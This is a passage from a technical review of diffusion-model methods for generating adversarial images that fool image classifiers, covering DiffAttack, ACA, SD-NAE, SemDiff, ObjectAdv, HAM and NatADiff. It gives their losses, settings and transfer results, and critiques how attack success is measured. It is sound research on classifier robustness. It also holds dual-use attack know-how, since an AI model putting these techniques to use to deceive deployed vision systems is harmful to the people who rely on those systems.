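Chen, Cheng and colleagues also compared steering at every step with a variant that used the entire query budget on the starting latent and then ran the sampler without further changes. At half the budget, 360 queries, ResNet-50's accuracy was 34.5% with this variant and 21.8% when they spread the queries over the steps. The per-step version was about six times faster, because each query required only decoding a latent rather than running the remaining sampling steps. Its FID was slightly worse, at 59.7 against 58.6, because the limit of 0.1 applies separately to each step and the changes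 can add up.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues tried two additions to the method. One adds classifier-free guidance towards the runner-up class, which steers the image towards, for example, a tennis ball. Used alone, it hardly fooled ResNet-50, which kept 85.2% accuracy. Combined with the latent changes, at the stronger of two settings and with 720 queries, it cut average accuracy across the eleven classifiers to 6.1% but raised FID to 67.4. They warn that this guidance can introduce features of the runner-up class, in which case some of the extra "errors" may be correct answers. The other addition searches for a small change to the prompt's numerical representation. It lowered average accuracy by 5.9 to 24.6 points, depending on the query method, and raised FID by at most 0.7.

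AdvDiffEdit, introduced in *Decision Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models* (Wang and Cullina, 2026), does without even the probabilities and uses only the classifier's decision to accept or reject each picture. It repeatedly adds some noise to the image and removes it, searching for noise that leads to the wrong decision.

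## Optimising the latent or the prompt: DiffAttack and related methods

AdvDiff and AdvDiffuser take the classifier's gradient on pictures that still contain noise, where an ordinary classifier is unreliable. A second family of attacks runs the denoising chain to the end and measures the classifier's loss on the finished picture. It then changes one of the inputs to the chain, either the latent from which denoising starts or the numerical form of the prompt, and runs the chain again. If $u$ stands for that input, $G(u)$ for the finished picture and $y$ for the intended class, the core of an untargeted attack is

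$$\min_u\ \log p_f(y\mid G(u)),$$

where $p_f$ is the surrogate classifier's probability. Most methods add terms that limit how much the picture changes.

These methods take a lot of computation because $G$ contains every denoising step and the decoder. The gradient has to pass back through all of them, and the program has to keep the intermediate results in memory. In practice, the methods use fewer denoising steps, work on small images or approximate the gradient.

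DiffAttack often appears in lists of guided-sampling attacks, but it belongs to this second family. It searches for a better starting latent, and the sampler then runs as usual. (An unrelated attack on purification defences has the same name.)

### How DiffAttack changes a photograph

DiffAttack starts from a photograph with a known label, resized to 224 × 224 pixels, and uses Stable Diffusion. It works as follows:

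1. DDIM inversion takes the photograph's latent back through 5 of the sampler's 20 steps. The result is noisy, but it still contains the layout of the scene.
2. The program adjusts the numerical form of the empty prompt, which classifier-free guidance uses for its unconditional prediction, until denoising reproduces the photograph closely.
3. It denoises the latent over the same five steps, with the name of the photograph's class as the prompt, decodes the result and computes the loss.
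4. It changes the latent to lower the loss and returns to step 3, for 30 iterations in all.

The loss has three terms, and Chen, Chen and colleagues chose the weights by experiment:

$$\mathcal L=10\,\mathcal L_{\text{attack}}+10{,}000\,\mathcal L_{\text{transfer}}+100\,\mathcal L_{\text{structure}}.$$

The first term, $\mathcal L_{\text{attack}}$, is the log-probability that the surrogate classifier gives to the photograph's label. Lowering it pushes the picture away from that label without favouring any other class. As in the untargeted version of AdvDiff, this continues after the classifier gets the label wrong. The optimiser, AdamW, limits the change because it usually moves each entry of the latent by no more than about its learning rate per iteration. At the rate of 0.01 used here, 30 iterations shift an entry by roughly 0.3 at most.

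The second term uses the cross-attention maps, which record how strongly each part of the latent draws on the class name in the prompt. In a photograph of a lemon, the map for "lemon" is bright over the fruit and dark elsewhere. DiffAttack averages these maps over the denoising steps and minimises the variance of the result:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{transfer}}=\text{Var}\big(\text{Average}(\text{Cross}(x_t,t,C))\big),$$

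where $C$ is the class name. If a map had only four cells with values 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, its variance would be 0.095, and it would fall to zero if every cell had the same value. Stable Diffusion has learned to connect words with regions of a picture, so Chen, Chen and colleagues treat it as a second recogniser. They expect a picture that confuses it to confuse other classifiers too. But this term works against label preservation. If the diffusion model can no longer locate the lemon, a person may also find it harder to see one.

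The third term protects the layout. Self-attention maps record how strongly each part of the latent draws on every other part. DiffAttack keeps an untouched copy of the inverted latent and penalises the squared distance between the two sets of maps,

$$\mathcal L_{\text{structure}}=\|S_t-S_{t(\text{fix})}\|_2^2.$$

These self-attention maps capture shapes and arrangement but little of appearance, so colour and surface texture can still change fairly freely. This is a weakness for classes with similar shapes, because replacing the lemon with a tennis ball might leave the maps much the same.

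Chen, Chen and colleagues noticed a problem of this kind in Natural Color Fool (NCF), a rival attack that recolours photographs. NCF did unusually well on a set of bird photographs, where it cut accuracy to 18.3% on two classifiers it had not used. They point out that colour distinguishes many of the species, so recolouring a bird can change its true class and inflate the success rate. DiffAttack cut accuracy to 18.0% in the same test with much smaller changes (an LPIPS of 0.122 against 0.335). But its structure term doesn't protect colour either, so some of its successes may also come from changing the bird's true class.

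### Transfer to other classifiers

The main experiment used 1,000 ImageNet-compatible photographs and eleven classifiers: five convolutional networks, four transformers and two MLPs, a simpler type of network. The classifiers' mean accuracy on the unaltered photographs was 89.4%. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DiffAttack reduced the mean accuracy of the other ten to 39.2%. The best pixel attack, S²I-FGSM, which could change each colour value by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, reduced it to 40.9%.

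S²I-FGSM did far better than DiffAttack on older convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 and VGG-19. It left VGG-19 with 9.2% accuracy, compared with 24.4% under DiffAttack. DiffAttack did better on all four transformers, including ViT-B, where accuracy was 48.8% compared with 63.9% under S²I-FGSM. DiffAttack is therefore more useful to a researcher looking for failures that very different classifiers share than the 1.7-point gap in the averages suggests.

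The journal version has the same main figures and adds surrogates. DiffAttack had the lowest average accuracy on six of the nine surrogates, though sometimes only narrowly. The table includes the other three. Accuracy is the mean over the ten other classifiers, and lower means a stronger attack.

| Surrogate | Accuracy, DiffAttack | Accuracy, best pixel attack | FID, DiffAttack | FID, that pixel attack |
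|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39.2% | 40.9% | 62.6 | 79.8 |
| VGG-19 | 38.2% | 49.0% | 63.9 | 82.9 |
| Inception-v3 | 65.4% | 58.4% | 62.3 | 92.5 |
| ConvNeXt | 22.2% | 20.5% | 73.3 | 99.4 |
| DeiT-B | 31.2% | 25.7% | 67.6 | 75.8 |

The original photographs have an FID of 57.8, so DiffAttack's pictures are closer to real ones by this measure in every row, including those where it does worse on accuracy. However, on the same graphics card, DiffAttack took 29.9 seconds and about 14 gigabytes of memory per picture, compared with 5.5 seconds and 0.3 gigabytes for S²I-FGSM.

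Comparing DiffAttack with individual pixel-based attacks is also an easy test, because attackers can combine several of them. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, the best combination cut accuracy to 26.2%, far below DiffAttack's 38.2%, but its FID was 104.5. When Chen, Chen and colleagues removed DiffAttack's structure controls, accuracy fell to 25.5% and FID rose to 96.2. DiffAttack therefore narrowly beats the combined attack at a similar level of distortion, but its strength depends heavily on how much the image may change.

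Making a classifier output a particular wrong class was much harder. A targeted version of DiffAttack without the cross-attention term succeeded on VGG-19 for 61.4% of pictures, but its average success rate on the other classifiers was 0.1%, and no competing method exceeded 0.6%. A tenfold higher learning rate raised DiffAttack's two figures to 99.8% and 3.7%, but it also doubled FID to 147.2 and raised LPIPS from 0.143 to 0.508. Pictures changed this much may no longer show the labelled class, so a successful attack is weak evidence that the classifier fails to recognise that class.

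### What keeps the picture close to the original

Chen, Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. Inversion depth affected image quality most, with an FID of 97.9 when inverting 10 of the 20 steps and 66.7 when inverting 5. The self-attention term lowered FID only to 63.5, and the correction to the empty prompt lowered it further to 62.3. So DiffAttack preserves the picture mainly by starting late in the denoising chain, after the layout has formed.

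The cross-attention term, which is meant to deceive the diffusion model and gets much of the attention in the paper, also contributed little. The other classifiers' mean accuracy was 66.5% without it and 65.4% with it. The class name in the prompt mattered more, as accuracy was 70.0% without it. When Chen, Chen and colleagues removed the diffusion model and applied the same optimisation directly to the pixels, accuracy was 74.5%. The difference was larger on four classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples, where accuracy was 68.0% for the pixel version and 46.9% for DiffAttack without the cross-attention term. Most of the transfer therefore comes from making changes through the denoiser, which removes fine noise that would fool only the surrogate.

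They also tested a mask that confined the changes to the object, the reverse of what AdvDiffuser does. LPIPS halved to about 0.064, but accuracy on the other classifiers rose from 65.4% to between 73% and 77%. They suggest that classifiers use the background as well as the object, so an attack that can't change the background loses some of its effect.

### Inverting the photograph completely

*Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACA, which inverts the photograph through all 50 steps to the starting noise, with a caption from the image-captioning model BLIP-2 as the prompt. ACA treats the pictures Stable Diffusion can produce as a surface, or manifold, of natural images and moves along it until the classifier fails. To do this, it adds a change $\delta$ to the noise and limits every entry of $\delta$ to 0.1. It chooses $\delta$ to cause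 misclassification, with a weak penalty on the squared distance from the original.

Backpropagation through 50 denoising steps would exhaust the memory, so ACA uses what Chen, Li and colleagues call a skip gradient. With the noise $\epsilon$ in the noising formula held fixed, the derivative of $x_0$ with respect to $x_t$ is $1/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, or about 14.6 at the noisiest step. ACA replaces the whole chain of derivatives with this constant, which has no effect on the update because ACA normalises the gradient and uses only its sign. In practice, the method applies the classifier's gradient at the finished picture to the starting noise, much as AdvDiff does between passes. The approximation is rough because the predicted noise depends on $x_t$, and over 50 steps that dependence determines what the picture becomes.

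ACA still works as an attack. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, its average success rate on nine other classifiers was 59.5%, compared with 41.9% for NCF, the best competing method. As a control, Chen, Li and colleagues inverted and reconstructed the photographs without attacking them. The ten classifiers got 7.4% of the reconstructions wrong and 6.8% of the originals, so inversion alone explains almost none of the attack's success.

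ACA can change shape, texture and colour together. In one example it alters both the sky and the surface of a hot-air balloon. The limit of 0.1 applies to the noise and does not imply a fixed limit on changes to the picture. Chen, Li and colleagues acknowledge that the main subject sometimes changes and suggest that the automatic captions may describe those photographs badly. This points to a weakness in the design, which relies on the caption to keep the picture on its subject but does not ensure that the caption names the labelled class.

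### Changing the word instead of the picture

*SD-NAE* starts from a text prompt, such as "A high-quality image of cat", instead of a photograph. It keeps the starting noise fixed and changes only the token embedding of "cat", the list of numbers that represents the word before the text encoder processes the prompt. The loss pushes the classifier's prediction away from "cat", and an optional second term keeps the embedding near its original value. According to the paper, this term is often unnecessary when there are few optimisation steps, because the embedding can't move far.

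The researchers started with 100 random ImageNet classes and kept the 25 on which ResNet-50 correctly classified at least 90% of ordinary generated pictures. They then picked ten unambiguous ones, including broccoli, gorilla and candle, and prepared 20 starting noises for each. Every starting noise gave a correctly classified picture, so the later errors can be attributed to the optimisation. Changing the token embedding for up to 20 iterations produced a picture that fooled ResNet-50 and still showed the intended class in 43.5% of the 200 runs. Judging whether a picture shows the intended class is more reliable with such easy classes, but the result may not carry over to ImageNet's many similar breeds.

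Changing the text encoder's output instead succeeded in 20% of runs, and changing the latent succeeded in only 10%. *SD-NAE* offers two explanations. A gradient may weaken as it passes back through many denoising steps, and a change to the encoder's output spreads over all the words, including meaningless padding. The learning rate could matter too. At *SD-NAE*'s rate of 0.001, 20 iterations move an entry by about 0.02, which is tiny compared with the starting noise's standard deviation of 1. If the latent test used the same rate, it could hardly have changed the latent enough to succeed.

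DiffAttack's experiments favoured changing the latent over changing the prompt. Chen, Chen and colleagues also tried optimising the prompt, starting from the name of the classifier's second choice. This fooled the surrogate, Inception-v3, about as well as changing the latent did (13.4% accuracy for the prompt, 13.9% for the latent), but the other classifiers kept 80.1% accuracy, compared with 65.4% for the latent. These results are compatible with *SD-NAE*'s, because *SD-NAE* counted errors only on the classifier that supplied the gradients. Changing the prompt may work well for finding one classifier's errors but poorly for finding errors that several classifiers share.

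### Named attributes

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SemDiff*, also start from random noise, but they change features that people can name. For each attribute, such as "smiling" or "pointed ears of cat", they train a small network that edits the deepest layer of the diffusion model's noise predictor. The attack then searches for a weight for each attribute. It minimises

$$\text{CE}(f(\hat x_0),y_a)+\lambda_1\,\text{CE}(g(\hat x_0),y)+\lambda_2\sum_i|w_i|,$$

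where CE is the cross-entropy loss, $f$ the attacked classifier, $g$ a second classifier, $y_a$ the target class and $w_i$ the attribute weights at the current step. The first term pulls $f$ towards the wrong answer, the second keeps $g$ on the intended class, and the third keeps the changes small. SemDiff computes these losses on the predicted picture $\hat x_0$ at each step instead of waiting for the finished one, so it lies between the two families. It edits only the early part of the chain, where meaning rather than texture takes shape.

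ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of SemDiff's generated dogs as cats, with an FID of 26.4. For AdvDiff, the figures were 96.9% and 30.5. But three of SemDiff's four attributes for this task were cat fur, a cat's short snout and a cat's pointed ears, and adding enough of all three would turn the dog into a cat. Only the second classifier and the penalty on the weights prevent this, and the second classifier can make mistakes too. A different experiment on ImageNet is less open to this objection because its attributes were sun, fog and several kinds of blur, which don't belong to any class. SemDiff still fooled ResNet-50 with 98.5% of those pictures.

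The attribute names don't fully describe the changes either, because Dai, Liu and colleagues train each attribute network partly to fool the classifier. In a test of making the classifier label women as men, a "strong jawline" network trained this way succeeded 99.2% of the time on its own. Without the adversarial training, the same attribute succeeded 45.6% of the time, even with a larger average weight, so the first network had evidently learned to change something besides the jawline.

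### Changing only the object

*ObjectAdv* (Zhao, Liang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) returns to labelled photographs and uses a mask to confine changes to the object, an idea that had weakened DiffAttack. It builds the mask from the cross-attention maps for the class name and copies everything outside it from the original photograph. The attack acts only on the last 5 of 50 denoising steps, or a tenth of the chain, compared with a quarter in DiffAttack.

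ObjectAdv also changes the prompt during those steps. It first denoises with the name of the true class, so that the right shape forms, and then switches to a closely related class that ChatGPT suggested. For a lorikeet, a small parrot, the second prompt names a cockatoo. Using only the wrong name deformed the bird, and using only the right name made the attack ineffective. Another loss term pushes the object's cross-attention maps away from those of the original, and a smoothing step hides the edge of the mask.

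ObjectAdv fooled ResNet-50 in 99.2% of cases, with an FID of 26.8. Without the prompt switch the rate was 93.8%, so the switch isn't essential to fooling this classifier. But it raises the risk of changing the image's true class, because it draws cockatoo details onto the lorikeet. The late start should preserve the bird's outline, but colour and plumage can be what distinguishes the species. The mask doesn't prevent this, because it preserves only the surroundings.

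### Correcting the latent at every step

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation*, criticise DiffAttack and ACA because a single change to the starting latent has to survive every denoising step that follows. They compared the predicted noise along attacked and unattacked chains and found that the difference grew towards the end. Their method, HAM, changes the latent after every step, as AdvDiff does, but before each change it simulates the rest of the chain and takes the classifier's gradient on the finished picture. With ten steps left, HAM simulates 10 steps, then 9, then 8 and so on, for a total of 55.

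After each change, HAM restores the mean and standard deviation of every channel of the latent to those of the original photograph's latent $z^*_t$ at the same noise level:

$$\hat z_t\leftarrow\mu(z^*_t)+\sigma(z^*_t)\,\frac{\hat z_t-\mu(\hat z_t)}{\sigma(\hat z_t)}.$$

This keeps the latent within the range that the denoiser can handle. HAM also drops the text prompt, which Wang, Wang and colleagues consider a source of instability, and applies the model's self-attention twice instead. They found that HAM transferred 10–20% better to ordinary classifiers than earlier attacks, with an FID 1.0 to 1.2 lower. However, the correction holds overall statistics in place, and these could be nearly the same for a lemon and a tennis ball of the same size and colour.

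Two other methods edit pictures by adding noise and removing it. Xue and colleagues' Diff-PGD (2023) combines PGD with a diffusion model. According to Zhao and colleagues, it repeatedly adds and removes noise to clear away the noise patterns that PGD leaves. Diff-PGD prioritises control and stealth, and also covers style-guided and physical attacks. Wang and Cullina's AdvDiffEdit has only accept-or-reject decisions to guide its search, and these don't show how close a failed attempt came to succeeding.

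### How firmly each method holds to a labelled original

| Method | Starting point | What the attack changes | What holds the intended class in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectAdv | Photograph, 5 of 50 steps inverted | Latent inside the object's mask | Late start, self-attention match |
| DiffAttack | Photograph, 5 of 20 steps inverted | Latent | Late start, self-attention match, class name |
| HAM | Photograph, inverted part of the way | Latent after every step | Late start, channel means and deviations |
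| ACA | Photograph, all 50 steps inverted | Starting noise | Caption, weak distance penalty |
| SemDiff | Random noise | Attribute weights | Second classifier, penalty on weights |
| SD-NAE | Random noise | Embedding of the class word | Fixed noise, few small steps |

Zhao and colleagues compared three of the methods that start from photographs, measuring each result's distance from the original under the same conditions. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, LPIPS was 0.053 for ObjectAdv, 0.137 for DiffAttack and 0.336 for ACA, increasing with how much of the chain each method reruns. SemDiff and SD-NAE have no photograph with a verified label. Researchers can compare their results with the image that the same noise produces without an attack, but somebody still has to check what that image shows.

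Zhao and colleagues argue that earlier diffusion attacks transfer well mainly because they distort the image. To test this, they counted only images with a PSNR above 22 (PSNR measures pixel-by-pixel similarity to the original). DiffAttack's average success rate over six classifiers, including the surrogate, fell from 67.8% to 36.7%. With a filter based on FID instead, it fell to 28.2%. ObjectAdv's success rate was 54.3% without filtering and hardly changed under either filter.

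The PSNR filter shows that DiffAttack often strays from its original, but that doesn't appear to be why its pictures fool other classifiers. Its success on the surrogate fell from 96.3% to 54.2% under the filter, which makes sense only if rejected pictures count as failures. Between 54% and 58% of its pictures must then have passed. Success on ViT-B fell from 51.2% to 27.8% of all pictures, which is 48% to 51% of those that passed, so the less distorted pictures transferred about as well as the full set. Failing the filter also doesn't make a picture unnatural. The filter rejected nearly everything from AdvDiff, whose average success rate fell from 68.5% to 0.5%, because AdvDiff's pictures have no original to match.

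## Hidden pixel changes or visible features of the other class

LPIPS and PSNR measure how much a picture has changed, but not what has changed. A generated lemon that is classified as a tennis ball may look just like the lemon the generator would have produced without steering, with a faint added pattern that affects only the classifier. It is then a conventional bounded adversarial example built on a generated image. Or the lemon may have the yellow felt and curved white seam of a tennis ball. Such a picture could expose a shortcut that many classifiers share, but it is also closer to being a picture of a tennis ball. How the surrogate classifier learned its classes largely determines which kind of change the steering produces.

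### Why an ordinary classifier's gradient leaves little to see

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, studied off-the-shelf classifiers as guides for ordinary image generation. In one test, ResNet-50 classified the predicted clean image $\hat x_0$ to steer an ImageNet diffusion model towards "indigo bird". They compared the classifier's loss during sampling with its loss on 100 real photographs of indigo birds. The loss became low even in a run that failed to produce the bird, so the classifier's confidence did not show that the guidance had worked.

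Their explanation is that an ordinary classifier's loss can change abruptly between nearly identical images. The quickest way to lower it is then often a tiny change with no visible meaning. Training on noisy images smooths the loss. If a loss $\ell$ lies between 0 and $C$, and $\hat\ell$ is its average over Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma_t$, then

$$|\hat\ell(x)-\hat\ell(x')|\le\frac{C}{\sigma_t}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\|x-x'\|_2.$$

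With $C=1$ and $\sigma_t=0.5$, the averaged loss changes by at most 1.6 per unit of distance. At $\sigma_t=0.01$ the limit is 80, so the protection weakens as noise is removed from the picture. The bound is also too loose to rule out invisible changes. On a colour scale from −1 to 1, shifting every colour value of a 256 × 256 picture by 8 levels out of 255 moves it a distance of about 28, far enough for the bound to allow the loss to fall from 1 to 0. The inequality therefore gives a reason to expect noise training to help, but not an estimate of how much.

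Shen and colleagues started from a random background and took 1,000 gradient steps towards "cock" or "goldfinch" without any diffusion model. The gradients of a classifier trained on noisy images produced a picture resembling the bird, while those of an ordinary ResNet-50 produced nothing recognisable. When they averaged ResNet-50's gradient over ten transforms of the picture, such as shifts, resizing, colour changes and cut-out patches, the bird's colour and shape began to emerge. Shifting the picture disrupts a pattern that relies on exact pixel positions but preserves visible features such as a cock's red comb.

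The gradient of an ordinary classifier is also erratic. In *GradCheck*, Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024) trained two classifiers on synthetic pictures of four kinds of sports ball, one on clean pictures and the other on noisy ones. They used each to guide the same diffusion model and compared the direction of the guidance from one step to the next. With the clean-trained classifier, successive directions were almost at right angles, as random vectors in so many dimensions would be. That classifier assigned the requested class to only 15.6% of the pictures made with its guidance, below the 25% expected by chance. The noise-trained classifier assigned it to 96.9% of the pictures made with its own guidance.

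Using $\hat x_0$ raised the clean-trained classifier's figure to 39.1%. Adding ADAM, an optimiser that averages gradients over successive steps, raised it to 85.9% and lowered FID from 126.5 to 24.3, slightly better than the noise-trained classifier's 26.6. ADAM alone did not help, presumably because averaging meaningless gradients doesn't produce a useful direction. The samples had only 64 pictures, and the percentages come from the same classifier that guided the sampling, but the FID suggests that the pictures did show balls. An ordinary classifier can therefore guide a sampler to visible features, at least when the classes are few and distinct.

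In a follow-up, *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) found that an ordinary face classifier's accuracy fell to chance within the first quarter of the noising steps. Given $\hat x_0$ instead of the noisy image, the classifier was accurate again over much of the noise range, but its gradients still varied more between neighbouring steps than those of a classifier trained on noisy images. 

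Taking a long moving average of the gradients removed most of that difference.

*GradCheck* is weaker support than it may seem for the claim that ordinary guidance fools the classifier with a normal-looking picture, because without the corrections, its guidance mostly failed to make even the guiding classifier predict the target class. The two accounts are still compatible. With $\hat x_0$ as input, the guidance directions were most consistent near the end of sampling. Guidance is therefore steady only after the layout has formed, when little except texture can still change, and changing the texture is enough to fool an ordinary classifier.

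Collins and colleagues propose that the diffusion model keeps the picture close to natural images while the gradient moves it to the nearest region that the classifier assigns to the target class. Such regions often lie imperceptibly close to natural images. In their examples, pictures generated with and without plain adversarial guidance, as in AdvDiff, look almost the same, while pictures generated with NatADiff clearly differ from the unguided ones. However, timesteps count down from 1,000 to the finished picture, and they started plain guidance only at 200 but NatADiff's classifier guidance at 700. A late start alone would keep the changes small, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference comes from the type of gradient.

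### The same gradient from a robust classifier

Work on counterfactual explanations is a fairer comparison. A visual counterfactual explanation is an altered photograph that shows what would have to change in the original for the classifier to label it, for example, a weevil. It should be realistic, stay close to the original and receive the target label with high confidence. It should also show the features that the classifier associates with the target class, so an invisible perturbation is useless as an explanation.

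In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) produce these pictures with a diffusion model that doesn't use class labels. They add noise to a photograph for half of the 200 steps, then denoise it with classifier guidance. They give the classifier $\hat x_0$ as its input and penalize distance from the original. The guidance acts throughout the second half of the chain, so it has far more opportunity to change the object than plain guidance had in the test by Collins and colleagues.

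They gave the method a photograph of a ladybird and the target "weevil". When the gradient came from an ordinary classifier, the transformer Swin, the picture hardly changed visibly, but Swin classified it as a weevil with 99% confidence. When the gradient came from a ResNet-50 made robust by adversarial training, that classifier was also confident, and the picture had acquired the features of a weevil. The photograph, target and diffusion model were the same in both cases. The late start can't explain the difference, which supports the account of Shen and colleagues.

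Robust classifiers are less accurate on ordinary photographs, though, and people mostly want explanations of the accurate ones. Augustin and colleagues therefore combine the two gradients. If the robust gradient lies within 30° of the ordinary one, they use it as it is. Otherwise they replace it with the nearest direction on a cone of 30° around the ordinary gradient:

$$u=\cos 30^\circ\,\hat v+\sin 30^\circ\,\hat w_\perp\approx0.87\,\hat v+0.5\,\hat w_\perp.$$

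Here $\hat v$ is the ordinary gradient and $\hat w_\perp$ is the part of the robust gradient at right angles to it, both scaled to length 1. The step still raises the ordinary classifier's score, and the second term adds visible content. With this change, the weevil image generated with Swin also looked like a weevil.

However, the added content comes from the robust classifier, not the one being explained. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) measured the angle between the two classifiers' gradients over 100 images and 100 steps and found that it exceeded 60° in 97.73% of cases. The projection is therefore nearly always active, and the paper concludes that the visible changes can't be credited to the explained classifier alone. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), an evaluation of such methods, tried to explain a random network, whose gradients are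 meaningless. The method still produced meaningful changes because the robust classifier supplied them. Retinal images have the same trade-off between realism and accuracy. *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023) also uses the cone projection to turn healthy retinas into diseased ones and back.

Even a robust gradient doesn't always produce a convincing object. In a study, 20 participants judged the changes meaningful in 62.0% of the pictures by Augustin and colleagues, and the whole picture realistic in 34.7%.

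These results are a problem for an attack, which is supposed to leave the image's true class unchanged. The successful weevil was meant to change its true class to the target class, but the attack success rate would count it the same as the ladybird with the hidden pattern. High success rates against robust classifiers are therefore especially hard to interpret. AdvDiffuser achieved near-perfect results on the most robust models of RobustBench by steering with gradients of this kind, so some of its pictures may have lost their intended class.

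### How NatADiff adds visible features

NatADiff, which Collins and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, tries to add enough of the target class to mislead classifiers while leaving the intended class recognisable. It is modelled on natural adversarial examples. Collins and colleagues took three misclassified photographs from ImageNet-A and mapped where ResNet-50's gradient for the wrong class was strongest. For a school bus classified as a snowplough, the gradient was concentrated on the bus and the snowbanks beside the road, and for a snail classified as a cockroach, on the snail and its shadow. If classifiers use such cues as shortcuts, a picture that contains them should fool several classifiers at once. In their slides, Collins and colleagues hypothesise that the features NatADiff adds correspond to these cues.

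The method uses Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 200 DDIM steps. At each step it makes three noise predictions: one without a prompt, one with the intended class as the prompt, and one with both classes, such as "tennis ball and lemon". Let $v_y$ be the second prediction minus the first, and $v_{\text{both}}$ the third minus the first. The sampler then uses

$$\hat\epsilon_t=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)+\omega(1-\mu)\,v_y+\rho\mu\,v_{\text{both}}-s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;g_t,$$

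where $z_t$ is the latent and $g_t$ the surrogate classifier's gradient. Collins and colleagues set $\omega=\rho=7.5$ and $\mu=0.2$, so the lemon prompt has a weight of 6 and the joint prompt a weight of 1.5. With $\mu=0$ the joint prompt drops out, leaving classifier-free guidance plus a classifier gradient, as in AdvDiff. They call the joint term adversarial boundary guidance. It comes entirely from the diffusion model, so the tennis-ball features it adds don't depend on the quirks of one classifier. Larger values of $\mu$ increase transfer, but the pictures then begin to show both objects, or only the target.

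To obtain $g_t$, NatADiff decodes the predicted clean latent into an image, applies a set of transforms to it and averages the classifier's raw scores over the results. It then takes the gradient of the target class's log-probability and rescales it to length 1. Shen and colleagues used the same remedy but averaged the gradients instead of the scores. AdvDiff's guidance fades once the classifier is confident of the target class, while NatADiff's weakens only as the noise level falls. NatADiff therefore keeps adding evidence for the tennis ball after the surrogate misclassifies the image, which may help transfer but may also make the lemon less recognizable.

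So much steering can pull the latent away from anything the denoiser can handle. Time-travel sampling gives the model a chance to repair it. Between timesteps 800 and 500, when the main shapes form, the sampler takes a step, adds back the noise it has just removed, and takes the step again, five times in all. This repetition partly explains why NatADiff takes 103 seconds per picture, compared with 13.5 for plain guidance.

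After each run, the program checks whether the surrogate outputs the target class. If it doesn't, the program raises $s$ and tries again, up to five attempts in total.

In the targeted version, Collins and colleagues choose the target class at random. Their "untargeted" version also has a target, the class whose name is most similar to the intended one according to the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. They call this similarity targeting. A small change to the image may be enough to switch the classifier's output from one dog breed to a related one. They concede that such errors can be subtle and seem less serious. Targeting a similar class also makes it harder for a person to confirm that the breed in the image hasn't changed.

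### Transfer, transforms and purification

In the main experiment, Collins and colleagues generated 2,000 pictures per method with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and tested them on nine classifiers, including ResNet-50 itself and two adversarially trained networks. The transform defence averages the classifier's probabilities over crops, rotations and a greyscale version of each picture. The purification defence is DiffPure. The table gives attack success rates. "Plain guidance" is their own version of AdvDiff on Stable Diffusion, and its untargeted form also uses similarity targeting.

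| Attack | Nine classifiers, mean | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with transforms | ResNet-50 with purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 17.6% | 99.4% | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| AutoAttack | 18.4% | 100% | 79.4% | 23.5% |
| DiffAttack | 47.2% | 92.5% | 73.9% | 45.9% |
| ACA | 52.9% | 78.8% | 64.2% | 60.8% |
| Plain guidance, targeted | 39.0% | 99.6% | 35.2% | 35.0% |
| Plain guidance, untargeted | 45.7% | 99.9% | 65.8% | 42.4% |
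| NatADiff, targeted | 56.8% | 96.9% | 85.7% | 56.3% |
| NatADiff, untargeted | 68.2% | 99.3% | 96.6% | 71.3% |

The largest gap under transforms, 35.2% against 96.6% for NatADiff, compares random targets for the other method with similar targets for NatADiff. With random targets for both, the figures are 35.2% and 85.7%, and with similar targets for both, they are 65.8% and 96.6%. NatADiff is well ahead in both cases, but the choice of target accounts for a good part of the largest gap.

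The nine-classifier means include the surrogate, on which nearly every attack succeeds. Over the other eight classifiers, untargeted NatADiff has an average success rate of 64.3%, compared with 38.9% for untargeted plain guidance. The targeted versions average 51.8% and 31.4%. The two adversarially trained networks misclassified 65.3% and 66.8% of the untargeted NatADiff pictures, so adversarial training gave little protection against the attack.

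Guidance may have very little to do with why images made with plain guidance fool other classifiers. Under transforms, the targeted version fooled ResNet-50 35.2% of the time and the other eight classifiers between 25.5% and 33.4% of the time. Once the transforms had disabled the pattern made for ResNet-50, that classifier did about as badly as the others. The likely reason is errors that occur even without steering, for example when a bare class name is ambiguous (ImageNet has two classes called "crane", a bird and a machine).

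Collins and colleagues report a baseline only for real photographs, on which the nine classifiers had error rates of 2.9% to 10.9%. But a small side experiment suggests that the baseline for generated pictures is much higher. With ViT-H, a large transformer, as the surrogate and $s$ at a weak starting value of 20, each of the nine classifiers misclassified between 24% and 34% of 50 pictures. If the classifiers misclassify unsteered pictures about as often, plain targeted guidance adds almost nothing that transfers. NatADiff's own effect would then be perhaps half to two thirds of its reported transfer rates if the baseline is near 24%, and less if it is higher.

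Removing parts of the method one at a time shows where the extra transfer comes from. In the targeted version, the other eight classifiers' mean error rate was 51.8% with the full method, 46.7% without the joint prompt and 42.4% without the transforms. The transforms therefore matter more than boundary guidance at this low $\mu$. Without the transforms, success on ResNet-50 itself rose slightly, from 96.9% to 98.7%, as expected if the transforms suppress patterns that work only on the surrogate. The wording of the joint prompt made little difference.

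Surviving the transform defence is only limited evidence that an attack adds visible features of the other class. AutoAttack is designed to make changes too small to see, yet it fooled ResNet-50 79.4% of the time under transforms. NatADiff also computes its gradient through transformed pictures, so it is in effect optimised against this kind of defence.

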